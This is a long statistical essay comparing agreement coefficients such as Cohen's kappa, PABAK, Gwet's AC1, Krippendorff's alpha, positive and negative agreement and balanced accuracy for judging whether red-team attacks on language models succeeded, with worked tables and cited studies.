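PABAK and AC1 estimate chance agreement differently. PABAK assumes as much of it as if both raters had tossed a coin for every case. Under Gwet's model this is too much, so PABAK underestimates the true coefficient by up to 0.17. The gap is largest when each rater guesses on about 35% of cases. Xie prefers AC1 for a similar reason, and thinks it should rise as the split between categories becomes more uneven when two qualified raters agree on nearly everything.

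Researchers who want to keep kappa can report the prevalence and bias indices beside it, as Xie recommends. For the example judge at 1% prevalence, kappa is 0.46, the prevalence index is −0.96 and the bias index is −0.02. The prevalence index shows that almost all the agreement is on failures, which kappa alone does not show.

### Values for the example judge

The next table applies the formulas to the example judge. PABAK's expected agreement is 0.50 in every row.

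| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Expected agreement, kappa | Expected agreement, AC1 | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 97.2% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

All three coefficients start at 0.88. As successful attacks become rarer, PABAK and AC1 rise with observed agreement, and when only 1% succeed, AC1 is within 0.001 of observed agreement. When 99% succeed, the judge's missed successes lower PABAK to 0.80 and AC1 to 0.89, but both remain far above kappa, which is 0.15.

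AC1 and PABAK also remain steady in small samples. In the earlier example of 200 attacks, changing two labels took kappa from 1.00 to just below zero, but it lowers AC1 only to 0.99 and PABAK to 0.98. With one label changed, PABAK's standard error is about 0.01, twice that of observed agreement, while kappa's is 0.315. If both raters label every attack a failure, kappa is undefined, but AC1 and PABAK are both 1.

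### Simulation evidence

Gwet tested the coefficients on simulated data with a prevalence of 95%. Two raters labelled 20, 60, 80 or 100 cases, and he drew 500 samples for each setting. Because he chose how often the raters guessed, he could calculate the true coefficient and measure how far each coefficient's estimates fell below it on average.

| Share of cases guessed | True coefficient | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
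|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% by both raters | 0.95 | 32–39% too low | 4–5% too low | 0–1% too low |
| 20% by one, 5% by the other | 0.86 | 56–60% too low | about 12% too low | 1–2% too low |

AC1 also varied much less than kappa from sample to sample. With 100 cases and 5% guessing, the standard deviation was about 0.03 for AC1, 0.04 for PABAK and 0.16 for kappa. With 20 cases, kappa's standard deviation was 0.39, and the usual formula gave about a fifth of the true variance.

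Comparing standard deviations alone could unfairly favor AC1, because a coefficient that barely moves has a small standard deviation. But AC1 also separates good raters from worse ones more clearly. Under Gwet's model, when one rater's guessing rises from 5% to 20%, AC1 falls by about 0.09, or roughly 3.5 of its standard deviations at 100 cases. Kappa falls by about 0.26, but that is only 1.7 of its standard deviations.

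Gwet generated the simulated data with the same fair-coin guessing that he used to derive AC1, and he measured every coefficient against his own definition of true agreement. The simulation shows that 2 × *m* × (1 − *m*) is a good approximation when one class dominates and raters behave as his model assumes, but it cannot show that real raters behave that way.

Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, simulated ratings without Gwet's guessing model. They had eight simulated raters score 100 items on a scale, and averaged 500 runs for each combination of settings. The first rater's scores came from one of six distributions, some balanced and some heavily skewed. The other seven raters' scores scattered around the first rater's in one of six patterns, from close agreement to pure chance. They call a coefficient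 robust if it gives about the same value for a given pattern of scatter whichever distribution the items have.

On a nine-point scale, Fleiss' kappa varied widely within each of the five patterns with real agreement, with gaps of 0.35 to 0.65 between its highest and lowest values. Krippendorff's alpha behaved almost identically, ranging from 0.43 to 0.94 for one pattern of strong agreement. The gap for AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scores, was only 0.05 to 0.13, and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient performed about as well. A Fleiss' kappa of 0.70 could have come from any of the five patterns, so a reader could not tell from it how closely the raters agreed.

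When the other raters ignored the first one entirely, however, Fleiss' kappa and alpha stayed close to zero, as they should, while the Brennan-Prediger coefficient ranged from −0.09 to 0.09. Fleiss' kappa and alpha were therefore better at detecting an absence of agreement but worse at measuring how much agreement existed.

Quarfoot and Levine found similar gaps in real ratings. Eight experts scored 12 geometry problems on 14 traits. For "authenticity", which had some of the most skewed ratings, the coefficients ranged from 0.11 to 0.74. With only 12 problems, the standard errors were often around 0.2, but a gap of 0.63 is large even so. Both the simulation and the study used many-point scales on which near misses count as partial agreement, so the gaps may not be the same size for success-or-failure verdicts.

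### Why recent studies of language-model judgments chose AC1

Researchers who compare language models with human labellers have begun to use these arguments. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide which abstracts belong in a literature review. In the full test of 8,277 abstracts, the human screener had accepted only 34. The model agreed with the human on 86.4% of all the abstracts, but kappa was 0.045, while PABAK was 0.728 and AC1 was 0.843.

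One of the better arguments for the alternatives comes from a model trained to screen abstracts. Before training, it accepted nearly every abstract and agreed with the human on only 6.5%, yet its kappa was 0.001. After training, it caught 31 of the 34 relevant abstracts and rejected 86% of the rest. Kappa rose by only 0.044, while AC1 rose from −0.863 to 0.843.

The same trained model had a kappa of 0.875 on a smaller test in which 17 of 56 abstracts were relevant. Its error rates were somewhat higher in the full test, but most of the drop to 0.045 comes from prevalence, because kappa in the full test would have been only about 0.12 even with the error rates from the smaller test.

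AC1's chance term, which was 0.13 here, depends on how often the raters use each label. Yamoah and colleagues write that it does not, which is true of PABAK's chance term, so their reason for adding AC1 is partly mistaken. The human had also rejected about 97% of the abstracts the model accepted, so an AC1 of 0.843 does not mean that the model's positive labels were reliable.

*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) uses AC1 as its main measure. It compares four language models with human assessors who had judged whether documents were relevant to a search query. Only 27% of the judgments in one collection and 15% in the other were "relevant". The researchers grouped the query-document pairs into clusters by meaning, and many clusters were even more lopsided. In those clusters kappa fell towards zero while AC1 continued to vary,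 which they took as evidence that AC1 was still informative. They explain that AC1 takes its baseline from disagreement instead of chance agreement. This is literally correct for two classes, since AC1's baseline, 2 × *m* × (1 − *m*), is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool differ.

A coefficient that does not react to prevalence is well suited to comparing clusters. Mohtadi and Demartini flag a query as prone to bias when its AC1 differs widely between clusters. With kappa, many such differences would only reflect how many relevant documents each cluster held. AC1 reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose a model agrees with the human on 80% of pairs in two clusters. If "relevant" makes up half of all labels in one cluster and 10% in the other, AC1 is 0.60 in the first and 0.76 in the second, while PABAK is 0.60 in both.

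### The assumption of stability

The whole case depends on the assumption that an agreement coefficient should stay the same when only prevalence changes. This is reasonable if the coefficient is meant to describe the raters. In Anthropic's coding tests, 17.44% of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. At those rates, the example judge's kappa would fall from 0.88 to 0.32 even though its error rates stayed the same, while its AC1 would rise from 0.95 to 0.98. To a developer monitoring the judge with kappa, the judge would seem to get worse each time the defences improved.

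Critics reject this assumption, and object that a program that never reports a success would have an AC1 of 0.99 at 1% prevalence. AC1 and PABAK also satisfy the assumption only for some judges. Gwet shows that observed agreement does not depend on prevalence when each rater's sensitivity equals their specificity. The two are always equal in his model, because a coin toss is wrong equally often on successes and failures. He accepts that when they differ, every coefficient depends on prevalence to some extent, but adds that the effect on observed agreement is small if sensitivity and specificity are close.

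They may be far apart for judges of attacks. The stricter judge from the previous section misses four in ten successful attacks. Its AC1 is 0.61 and its PABAK is 0.60 on a balanced set, but both are 0.99 at 1% prevalence. The example judge has an AC1 of 0.98 and a PABAK of 0.96 at 1%, so both coefficients, like kappa, would rank the stricter judge first.

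## The case that a low value is the right answer

Other statisticians think kappa and alpha need no correcting. If raters almost never use a label, they argue, the data contain little evidence that the raters can recognise the cases it belongs to, so a reliability coefficient should be low. This view has been losing support. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), kappa and alpha still dominate among dozens of coefficients, but complaints about their paradoxes have grown since 2013. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, found that Gwet's 2008 paper on AC1 was cited three times in 2010 and 160 times in 2021.

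### Two doctors and a rare disease

Krippendorff defended alpha in a 2013 commentary, *A dissenting view on so-called paradoxes of reliability coefficients*. Gwet (2013) quotes its main example in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*. Two doctors give the same test for a rare disease to 1,000 people. Each finds one person with the disease, but not the same person, so they agree on 998 of the 1,000. Kappa is −0.001 and alpha is −0.0005. AC1 would be 0.998 and PABAK 0.996.

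Krippendorff calls such a test "totally unreliable". The doctors never agreed that anybody was ill, and each would treat a patient the other had cleared. Their 998 agreements show only that the test usually comes out negative, which would also be true of a broken test.

The argument rests on Krippendorff's definition of "reliability" in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* as the ability to rely on something, in this case the data coders have produced. On that definition, good raters can still produce unreliable data about a rare class. According to his guide *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, alpha is zero when observers cannot tell the cases apart, or when they assign labels at random in proportion to how common each label is.

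Artstein and Poesio find it surprising but justified that careful, accurate raters can get a low coefficient. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and two raters ignore every response and call a random 99% of attacks failures. They would agree on 98% of the attacks and both be right on at least 97%. Raters can therefore show that they read the responses only by agreeing on the rare label, not by having high overall agreement or accuracy.

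Artstein and Poesio also show that when two raters use a rare label equally often, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. For example, if each rater marks 20 of 1,000 attacks as successes and 12 of these are the same attacks, they agree on 98.4% of all attacks. But each rater confirms only 60% of the other's successes. Kappa is 0.59, while AC1 is 0.98.

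### Reliability as a share of variance

Gwet reports that Kraemer and colleagues also denied in 2002 that kappa has a paradox, and attributed its low values to the distribution of subjects. Classical test theory helps explain why someone would accept this view. Feng and Zhao write in *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016) that alpha is built on this theory. The theory defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases. The rest is measurement error. An exam that ranks a mixed class well may rank a class of equally good students badly, because most of the differences in their marks are noise.

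For two annotators with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent, kappa is exactly such a share:

kappa = *p* × (1 − *p*) × *J*² / [*q* × (1 − *q*)]

The denominator is the variance of one annotator's labels, and the numerator is the part of that variance due to whether the attacks really succeeded. With the example judge's error rates, true outcomes account for 78% of the variance on a balanced set but only 27% at 1% prevalence. At 1%, each annotator labels about 288 of every 10,000 attacks as successes, and 198 of those labels are wrong, so a set of successful attacks collected using one annotator's labels would consist mostly of failures.

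Epidemiologists have a similar reason to want a coefficient that depends on prevalence. They often compare how many patients and how many healthy people had some exposure, such as smoking, and express the difference as an odds ratio. If they misclassify exposure equally often in both groups, the measured odds ratio moves towards 1, the value for no association. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* concludes that kappa can, in some circumstances, indicate whether the odds ratio is free of this bias. It also cautions about measurement quality that varies and paired measurements whose errors are not independent.

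The same error rates weaken a measured association more when exposure is rare, and kappa is also lower then. Suppose the true odds ratio is 2 and researchers measure exposure with the example judge's error rates. The measured odds ratio would be 1.81 if half of the healthy people were exposed, but 1.31 if only 1% were. On a logarithmic scale, 86% of the association remains in the first case and 39% in the second, not far from the kappas of 0.88 and 0.46 at those prevalences.

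### Three judges at 1% prevalence

The next table compares the example judge with two useless ones. One always answers "failed", and the other flags 2.88% of attacks at random, the same share as the example judge. Each judge labels 10,000 attacks, of which 100 succeeded.

| Judge | True successes caught | False successes | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge | 90 | 198 | 97.9% | 0.46 | 0.958 | 0.978 |
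| Always "failed" | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Flags at random | 3 | 285 | 96.2% | 0 | 0.924 | 0.960 |

The judge that never reports a success has the highest PABAK and AC1. Even the random judge has an AC1 of 0.960, only 0.018 below the example judge's. The example judge has the highest kappa, and the other two have a kappa of zero. Those two match the situations in Krippendorff's guide, since one cannot tell the cases apart and the other labels them at random.

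PABAK always ranks judges by observed agreement, so it ranks a judge that always answers "failed" above a working judge whenever the working judge produces more false successes than true ones. For the example judge, that happens when fewer than about 2.2% of attacks succeed. Under AC1, the threshold is about 2.3%. Both coefficients would therefore rank the example judge higher at the 3.4% success rate of the 2025 agent competition, but lower at the 0.56% measured for attempts on Claude Opus 5 in the coding tests.

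Kappa is above zero for every judge that flags true successes at a higher rate than failures, and zero for every judge whose answers are unrelated to the responses. AC1 and PABAK don't guarantee this. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) notes that both can be positive when annotators pick their labels independently from the same lopsided distribution.

### How far AC1 can fall

AC1 can be high even when two raters agree as little as their label frequencies allow. In an example from Vach and Gerke, each of two raters gives the positive label to 90% of cases, and they disagree on 20%. They can't disagree on more, because each disagreement needs a negative label from one of them, and each rater gives that label to only 10% of cases. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

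The same calculation for other splits shows that AC1 can use only a small part of its scale when successes are rare. The calculation assumes that both raters use the "success" label equally often and never give it to the same case.

| Share each rater labels "success" | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10% | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 |
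| 1% | 98% | −0.01 | 0.98 |

At a 1% success rate, AC1 rises only from 0.98 for raters who never agree on a success to 1.00 for raters who always do.

*Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a simulation of seizure detection. Experts look for seizures in newborns on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and in one large dataset stretches without a seizure outnumbered seizures by about 50 to 1. The researchers generated artificial annotations with ratios from 1:1 to 50:1. At each ratio, they turned a growing share of the seizure samples into misses and added an equal number of false detections, which kept the total for each label constant.

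On balanced data, every coefficient fell from 1 to −1 as errors increased. At 50:1, kappa still fell from 1 to about 0. Fleiss' kappa and alpha gave the same values as Cohen's kappa. The range of AC1 shrank sharply once the ratio passed 10:1, and Kljajic and colleagues report that AC1 stayed above 0.9 even when every seizure sample was mislabelled. The AC1 formula implies that the range shrinks more slowly. With every seizure missed, AC1 is 0.78 at 10:1, passes 0.9 at about 21:1 and reaches 0.96 at 50:1.

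Gwet's simulation seemed to show the opposite, with AC1 separating good raters from worse ones more clearly than kappa did. The two results are compatible because AC1 mainly reflects the number of errors. Gwet's worse raters guessed on 20% of all cases instead of 5%, which lowered observed agreement considerably. In the seizure simulation, seizures were rare and errors could never outnumber them by more than two to one, so errors were rare too.

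### Telling experts from non-experts

Kljajic and colleagues also tested whether the coefficients can identify bad raters. They simulated groups of 30 raters, of whom between one and 29 were experts. In their main test, they replaced each of the other raters in turn with the rater being tested, and checked whether the group's agreement fell by more than sampling variation would explain. They scored the test by how accurately it passed experts and failed non-experts, giving more weight to groups with many experts. A test that passed everyone would have scored 0.656.

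| Simulated data | Test using Fleiss' kappa | Test using AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, non-experts report too many or too few seizures | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Balanced, non-experts err in no fixed direction | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 25:1, non-experts report too many or too few seizures | 0.964 | 0.848 |
| 25:1, non-experts err in no fixed direction | 0.987 | 0.802 |

AC1 did as well as kappa on balanced data but much worse when seizures were rare. The choice of coefficient made almost no difference in another kind of test, which compared an AI system's agreement with the human majority to the humans' agreement with each other. At 25:1, that test scored 0.842 and 0.854 with kappa, and 0.847 and 0.854 with AC1. Kljajic and colleagues conclude that AC1 may be unsuitable as the only measure of agreement when the classes are very uneven. Their simulated raters label each moment independently, unlike real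 experts, so the exact scores may not carry over to real annotations.

The study's real recordings give kappa's defenders useful evidence. Three experts annotated long recordings from 51 newborns in Cork, in which non-seizure outweighed seizure by about 50:1, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80. All three saw no seizure in 97.4% of the samples and a seizure in 1.4%, and they disagreed on the other 1.2%. A high kappa is harder to reach when one class is rare, but raters who recognise the rare cases can still reach it.

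### A different quantity

Vach and Gerke argue that kappa and AC1 estimate different things, because kappa compares observed agreement with an expected agreement and AC1 compares it with what is in effect an expected disagreement. AC1's supporters often present it instead as a repaired kappa.

Feng and Zhao report a similar objection from Krippendorff, who accepted AC1 as a chance-corrected coefficient only where expected agreement equals expected disagreement. With two classes, the two are equal only when the labels split evenly.

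The coincidence with a probability of disagreement isn't a strong objection by itself, since Gwet derived the formula as an estimate of how much raters guess. More importantly, collecting more data would not bring the two coefficients together. For the example judge at 1% prevalence, kappa would approach 0.46 and AC1 would approach 0.98 as the sample grew, so the gap is not an estimation error that a better formula could remove. A researcher who switches to AC1 is measuring a different quantity. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that of independent raters with the same totals, while AC1 measures how often raters agree once lucky guesses are removed, if Gwet's model of guessing is right.

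For the same reason, Vach and Gerke do not accept Gwet's simulation as proof that kappa is biased. In the usual statistical sense, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate, and the simulation compared kappa with the quantity that AC1 is meant to estimate.

Vach and Gerke conclude that researchers should not use the Landis and Koch bands for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. On those bands, all three judges in the earlier table would be rated "almost perfect", including the one that flags attacks at random. Vach and Gerke also advise against pooling AC1 and kappa in meta-analyses. They want reviewers to stop urging researchers to replace kappa with AC1 while keeping the same bands, which they regard as an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment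 rules".

Vach had already argued in a 2005 article that kappa's dependence on prevalence "does not matter". The 2023 paper makes the milder claim that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems, and that any reasonable measure must depend on both prevalence and observed agreement. It leaves open whether AC1 could have a separate role with its own scale, or even replace kappa if someone showed that AC1's concept is better.

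### Gwet's rejoinder

Gwet replies that an agreement coefficient should measure agreement. Two doctors who agree on 998 of 1,000 people agree strongly in any ordinary sense, so he argues that their coefficient should be high. He treats the test's ability to detect a rare disease as a separate question that needs a different study design. In his view, Kraemer and colleagues were making excuses for kappa when they blamed the distribution of subjects. Raters do not choose their cases, so he thinks it is unfair to penalise them for the make-up of the sample.

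Gwet also reverses Krippendorff's example. Suppose the disease is very common and the test is highly reliable. Two doctors each find one healthy person among the same 1,000 people, but not the same one, so they agree that the other 998 are ill. Kappa is again just below zero. Gwet takes this as proof that the low value has little to do with the quality of the test.

But Krippendorff's argument also works in reverse. These doctors never agreed that anybody was healthy, so the data do not show that the test can recognise a healthy person. Artstein and Poesio say that raters have to agree on the rare category even if it is not the one of interest. Likewise, when 99% of red-team attacks succeed, a low kappa means that the raters have not shown they can recognise a failed attack. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to know which defences held, but a minor one for a researcher who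 only wants examples of successful attacks.

For testing whether an instrument detects a rare trait, Gwet recommends the odds ratio. In a two-by-two table, this is the product of the two cells where the raters agree, divided by the product of the two cells where they disagree. It has an advantage here because the example judge's odds ratio is 441 at every prevalence, while the random judge's is 1. For Krippendorff's two doctors, however, the odds ratio is 0 because they never agreed on a patient, so the test does no better on the odds ratio than it did on kappa.

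Feng and Zhao object to Krippendorff's definition of reliability. They say he changed it over the years and once described alpha as a measure of agreement among observers. They hold that intercoder reliability concerns the coders' ability to give consistent results, not a researcher's ability to rely on the data.

They also report an experiment and a simulation in which alpha's estimate of chance agreement fell as the coding task became harder. Gwet's model of guessing shows how this can happen. Suppose no attack succeeded, and two raters toss a coin whenever they are unsure. If each guesses on 2% of cases, about 1% of their labels are "success" and alpha's estimate of chance agreement is 98%. If each guesses on 20%, about 10% of their labels are "success" and alpha's estimate drops to 82%, while AC1's rises from 2% to 18%.

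This is good evidence against reading alpha's chance term as the amount of guessing. It weakens the argument about rare classes less, because that argument does not depend on a theory of how raters guess. Two raters who never label the same attack a success have not shown that they can recognise one, whatever caused their disagreements.

### A poor judge or too few successes

A low kappa can mean that the judge is poor or that the sample contains few successes, and readers cannot tell which from kappa alone. The example judge has a kappa of 0.46 at 1% prevalence. A much worse judge, which mislabels 27% of successes and 27% of failures, has the same kappa on a balanced set, but its kappa would be 0.03 at 1% prevalence. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (2018) accepts that kappa therefore does not measure how reproducible a diagnosis is in general, and advises against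 reporting it alone.

When there are few rare cases, estimates of agreement on them are also very uncertain. In Krippendorff's example, the doctors flagged only two people between them and agreed on neither. If those two are treated as a random sample of the people the doctors would flag, a 95% interval for the share they would agree on runs from 0% to 84%. The data are compatible with both a useless test and a very good one, so they don't justify calling the test "totally unreliable", although nobody should rely on it yet.

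In *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding*, Krippendorff argues that when labels vary little, the data carry little information about reliability. He proposes two measures of that information, similar to the power of a statistical test, for researchers to report beside alpha. Artstein and Poesio cite his related rule for choosing a sample: each category should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two raters each label 10% of attacks as successes, that takes 500 cases. At 1%, it takes 50,000, unless the researchers deliberately collect more successful attacks.

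Feng and Zhao answer that alpha can still be low while agreement is high in data that meet Krippendorff's own standard for information. The example judge's kappa would still be 0.46 on a million attacks that included 10,000 true successes. With that much data, a lack of evidence cannot justify the low value. Kappa's defenders have to justify it by the poor quality of the judge's labels, since more than two thirds of the attacks that the judge calls successes are failures.

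### What each side has to concede

Kappa's defenders have to accept that kappa depends on both the raters and the sample, so a fall in kappa may mean only that fewer attacks succeeded. Kappa reliably separates working judges from useless ones, but the working judge with the highest kappa is not necessarily the best. At 1% prevalence, the stricter judge from the earlier examples has a higher kappa than the example judge, even though it misses far more successes.

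A high AC1 is not evidence that the raters can recognise a successful attack, even if their errors follow Gwet's model. In that case, AC1 fairly summarises how consistently they label the whole sample, but when nearly all attacks fail, most of that consistency is in labelling failures.

Agreement that an attack failed should count for more when it was harder to reach. Menzner and Leidner use the example of a picture that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. Annotators may dispute which animals are present, but they will all agree that no other animal is, so adding more animals to the list raises agreement without improving the labels. In an aircraft inspection, most boxes on the checklist should also stay empty, but confirming that a defect is absent is part of the engineer's work. Judging a flat refusal is like ruling out the other animals, while judging a long answer that turns out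 to contain nothing harmful is closer to the inspection. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting it with the observed agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient.

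## The case for a separate figure for each class

Defenders of kappa and supporters of AC1 disagree about which single number best summarises a table. In the second part of *High agreement but low kappa* (1990), Cicchetti and Feinstein argued for reporting two numbers, one for agreement on each class, positive and negative. Doctors already describe a diagnostic test with two numbers, its sensitivity and specificity. The manual for GATE, a language-processing toolkit, also recommends reporting both agreement figures beside kappa when classes are uneven.

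### Positive and negative agreement

Let *a* be the number of cases that both raters call successes and *d* the number that both call failures. Let *b* and *c* be the cases that only the first or only the second rater calls a success. Then

positive agreement = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

negative agreement = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*)

Positive agreement is the share of all "success" labels, from either rater, that the other rater matched. In Feinstein and Cicchetti's lopsided table, with 80 agreed successes, five agreed failures and 15 disputed cases, it is 0.91, while negative agreement is only 0.40. Kappa for the same table is 0.32, which doesn't show that the low agreement was on failures.

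Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, show that observed agreement is a weighted average of positive and negative agreement, each weighted by its class's share of all the labels. For the example judge at 1% prevalence, the success class gets less than 2% of the weight, so the observed agreement of 97.9% is almost entirely negative agreement.

The next table gives both figures at 1% prevalence for the three judges from the previous section and for the stricter judge that misses four in ten successes.

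| Judge | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Example judge | 0.46 | 0.989 |
| Stricter judge | 0.67 | 0.997 |
| Always "failed" | 0 | 0.995 |
| Flags at random | 0.015 | 0.980 |

Negative agreement is high for all four, and slightly higher for the program that always answers "failed" than for the example judge. Both useless judges are easy to identify from their positive agreement.

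### What a clinician wants to know

A doctor who has read a pair of X-rays may wonder whether a colleague would read them the same way. In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) argue that this is a question about agreement, whereas kappa measures reliability. Reliability here has the earlier sense of a share of variance, which depends on the mix of patients in the sample.

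To show the effect on kappa, they invented two tables that imitate the results of a study of joint damage. In each table, two rheumatologists judge 46 pairs of X-rays for whether the damage progressed, and they agree on 38 pairs. The rheumatologists see each pair in chronological order in one table and do not know the order in the other.

| Order of the X-rays | Both: progression | Disagree | Both: no progression | Kappa | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
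|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 33 | 8 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Unknown | 13 | 8 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Kappa is higher when the order of the X-rays is unknown. The separate figures show that when the X-rays are in chronological order, a colleague is more likely to confirm a finding of progression but much less likely to confirm a finding of no progression. De Vet and colleagues conclude that no single statistic can convey both pieces of information, and that doctors need both because the two findings have different consequences for the patient.

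They accept that a measure like kappa suits some other questions, such as whether a test can pick out the abnormal cases in a large population. A judge that searches thousands of attacks for a few successes does something similar, so their objection to kappa applies less directly to red-teaming. Their reason for separating the classes still applies, because missing a success and reporting a false one also have different consequences for a developer.

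### The link to F1

When one rater is the reference, positive agreement is the same as the F1 score, a common measure of classifiers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With the judge as the first rater, precision is the share of the judge's reported successes that are real, *a* / (*a* + *b*), and recall is the same as sensitivity, *a* / (*a* + *c*). Their harmonic mean is 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), the formula for positive agreement.

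Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, extend this to groups of experts, where the average F1 between pairs equals the average positive agreement. They were interested in tasks such as marking phrases in a text, where positive agreement can be calculated but kappa cannot, because nobody can say how many phrases the experts left unmarked. They also note that kappa approaches positive agreement as the number of negative cases grows.

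Red-teaming has a milder form of the same problem, because the number of failures depends on what the researchers count as an attempt. For example, the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues had four times as many chats as submissions. In the earlier example, where two annotators each mark 20 attacks as successes and agree on 12 of them, we can vary the number of flat refusals that both call failures.

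| Attacks in the set | Positive agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.998 |

Adding easy failures does not change positive agreement, because they are not evidence of how well the annotators agree on successes. Kappa rises towards positive agreement, and AC1 rises towards 1.

### Objections to positive agreement

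If the extra failures bring extra errors, positive agreement falls with prevalence, as kappa does.

| Prevalence | Positive agreement, example judge | Negative agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

De Vet and colleagues concede that prevalence affects their measures, but they argue that the effect now has a direct meaning. At 0.1% prevalence, when either the judge or the reference labels an attack a "success", there is only an 8% chance that the other does too. This is a good answer for someone who has to act on individual labels, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the judge has changed.

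Small numbers are a more serious problem. In the earlier example of 200 attacks with two agreed successes, changing one label lowers positive agreement from 1 to 0.67, and changing another lowers it to 0, just as with kappa. But positive agreement at least makes the lack of data obvious, because it depends only on attacks that at least one rater called a success. With one agreed success and one disputed case, there are only two such attacks, and treating them as a random sample gives a 95% interval for positive agreement from 0.02 to 0.99.

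Critics also object that neither figure has a baseline for chance. Cicchetti and Feinstein's proposal implies an answer, which is to read the two figures together. If two raters label at random and each calls a share *r* of cases successes, positive agreement is *r* and negative agreement is 1 − *r*. Chance can therefore make one figure high only by making the other low. When 99% of attacks succeed, raters who label at random at that rate would reach a positive agreement of 0.99, so negative agreement is the figure to check.

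Vanbelle and colleagues mention a different test, based on the share of cases both raters call positive among those that at least one calls positive. If this share is one half or less, the second rater is considered no better than a coin toss. At 1% prevalence, the example judge would fail, with a share of 90 out of 298, or 0.30. But a judge that really tossed a coin for every attack would score about 0.01, so the test is far too harsh when successes are rare.

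A researcher who does want to subtract chance will end up back at kappa. If the two raters call shares *r* and *c* of the cases successes, random labelling gives

expected positive agreement = 2 × *r* × *c* / (*r* + *c*)

Putting positive agreement and this expected value into the common form gives exactly Cohen's kappa, and the same is true of negative agreement. When successes are rare, kappa is close to positive agreement because expected positive agreement is small. For the example judge at 1% prevalence, expected positive agreement is only 0.015, so kappa is 0.456 and positive agreement is 0.464. When 99% of attacks succeed, kappa is instead close to negative agreement, at 0.15 compared with 0.16.

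When a class is rare, kappa is nearly the same as the separate figure for that class, so supporters of separate figures and defenders of kappa disagree less than they seem to. The advantage of separate figures is that readers can see which class each number describes.

Gwet, in the series *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002), does not think the proposal counts against summary coefficients. He treats agreement on positive and negative responses as a specific question that researchers can answer by restricting any coefficient to the category they care about. But when almost every attack fails, agreement on successes is usually the main question.

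### When sensitivity and specificity are the better pair

Positive agreement treats both raters alike, which suits two human annotators. When a judge is compared with reference labels, recall and precision are more useful because they show which errors the judge makes. The example judge's positive agreement of 0.46 combines a recall of 90% with a precision of 31%. A judge with 46% on both would have the same positive agreement but would miss more than half of the successful attacks.

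Sensitivity and specificity are also more useful when researchers check a judge at one prevalence and use it at another. The example judge has an F1 of 0.94 on a sample in which half the attacks succeeded, but its F1 would be 0.46 in a test where 1% succeed. Its sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, provided the new attacks are no harder to judge.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta (2025) recommend in *Balanced Accuracy* that sensitivity and specificity be combined into one figure for choosing between judges. They start from Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it equals (*J* + 1) / 2 and ranks judges in the same order. It is 0.94 for the example judge, 0.80 for the stricter one and 0.50 for both useless judges, at any prevalence.

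Their main argument concerns comparisons between models. If a judge's false-success rate is 1 − *Sp*, then

measured success rate = (1 − *Sp*) + *J* × true success rate

The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by *J*. If the true rates are 1% and 2%, the measured gap is 0.88 percentage points with the example judge and 0.60 with the stricter judge.

Collot and colleagues tested the idea in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking the models in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 70.7% for the average of the two classes' F1 scores, 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They reject kappa and alpha, arguing that a correction for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known, but they did not include either measure in the simulation.

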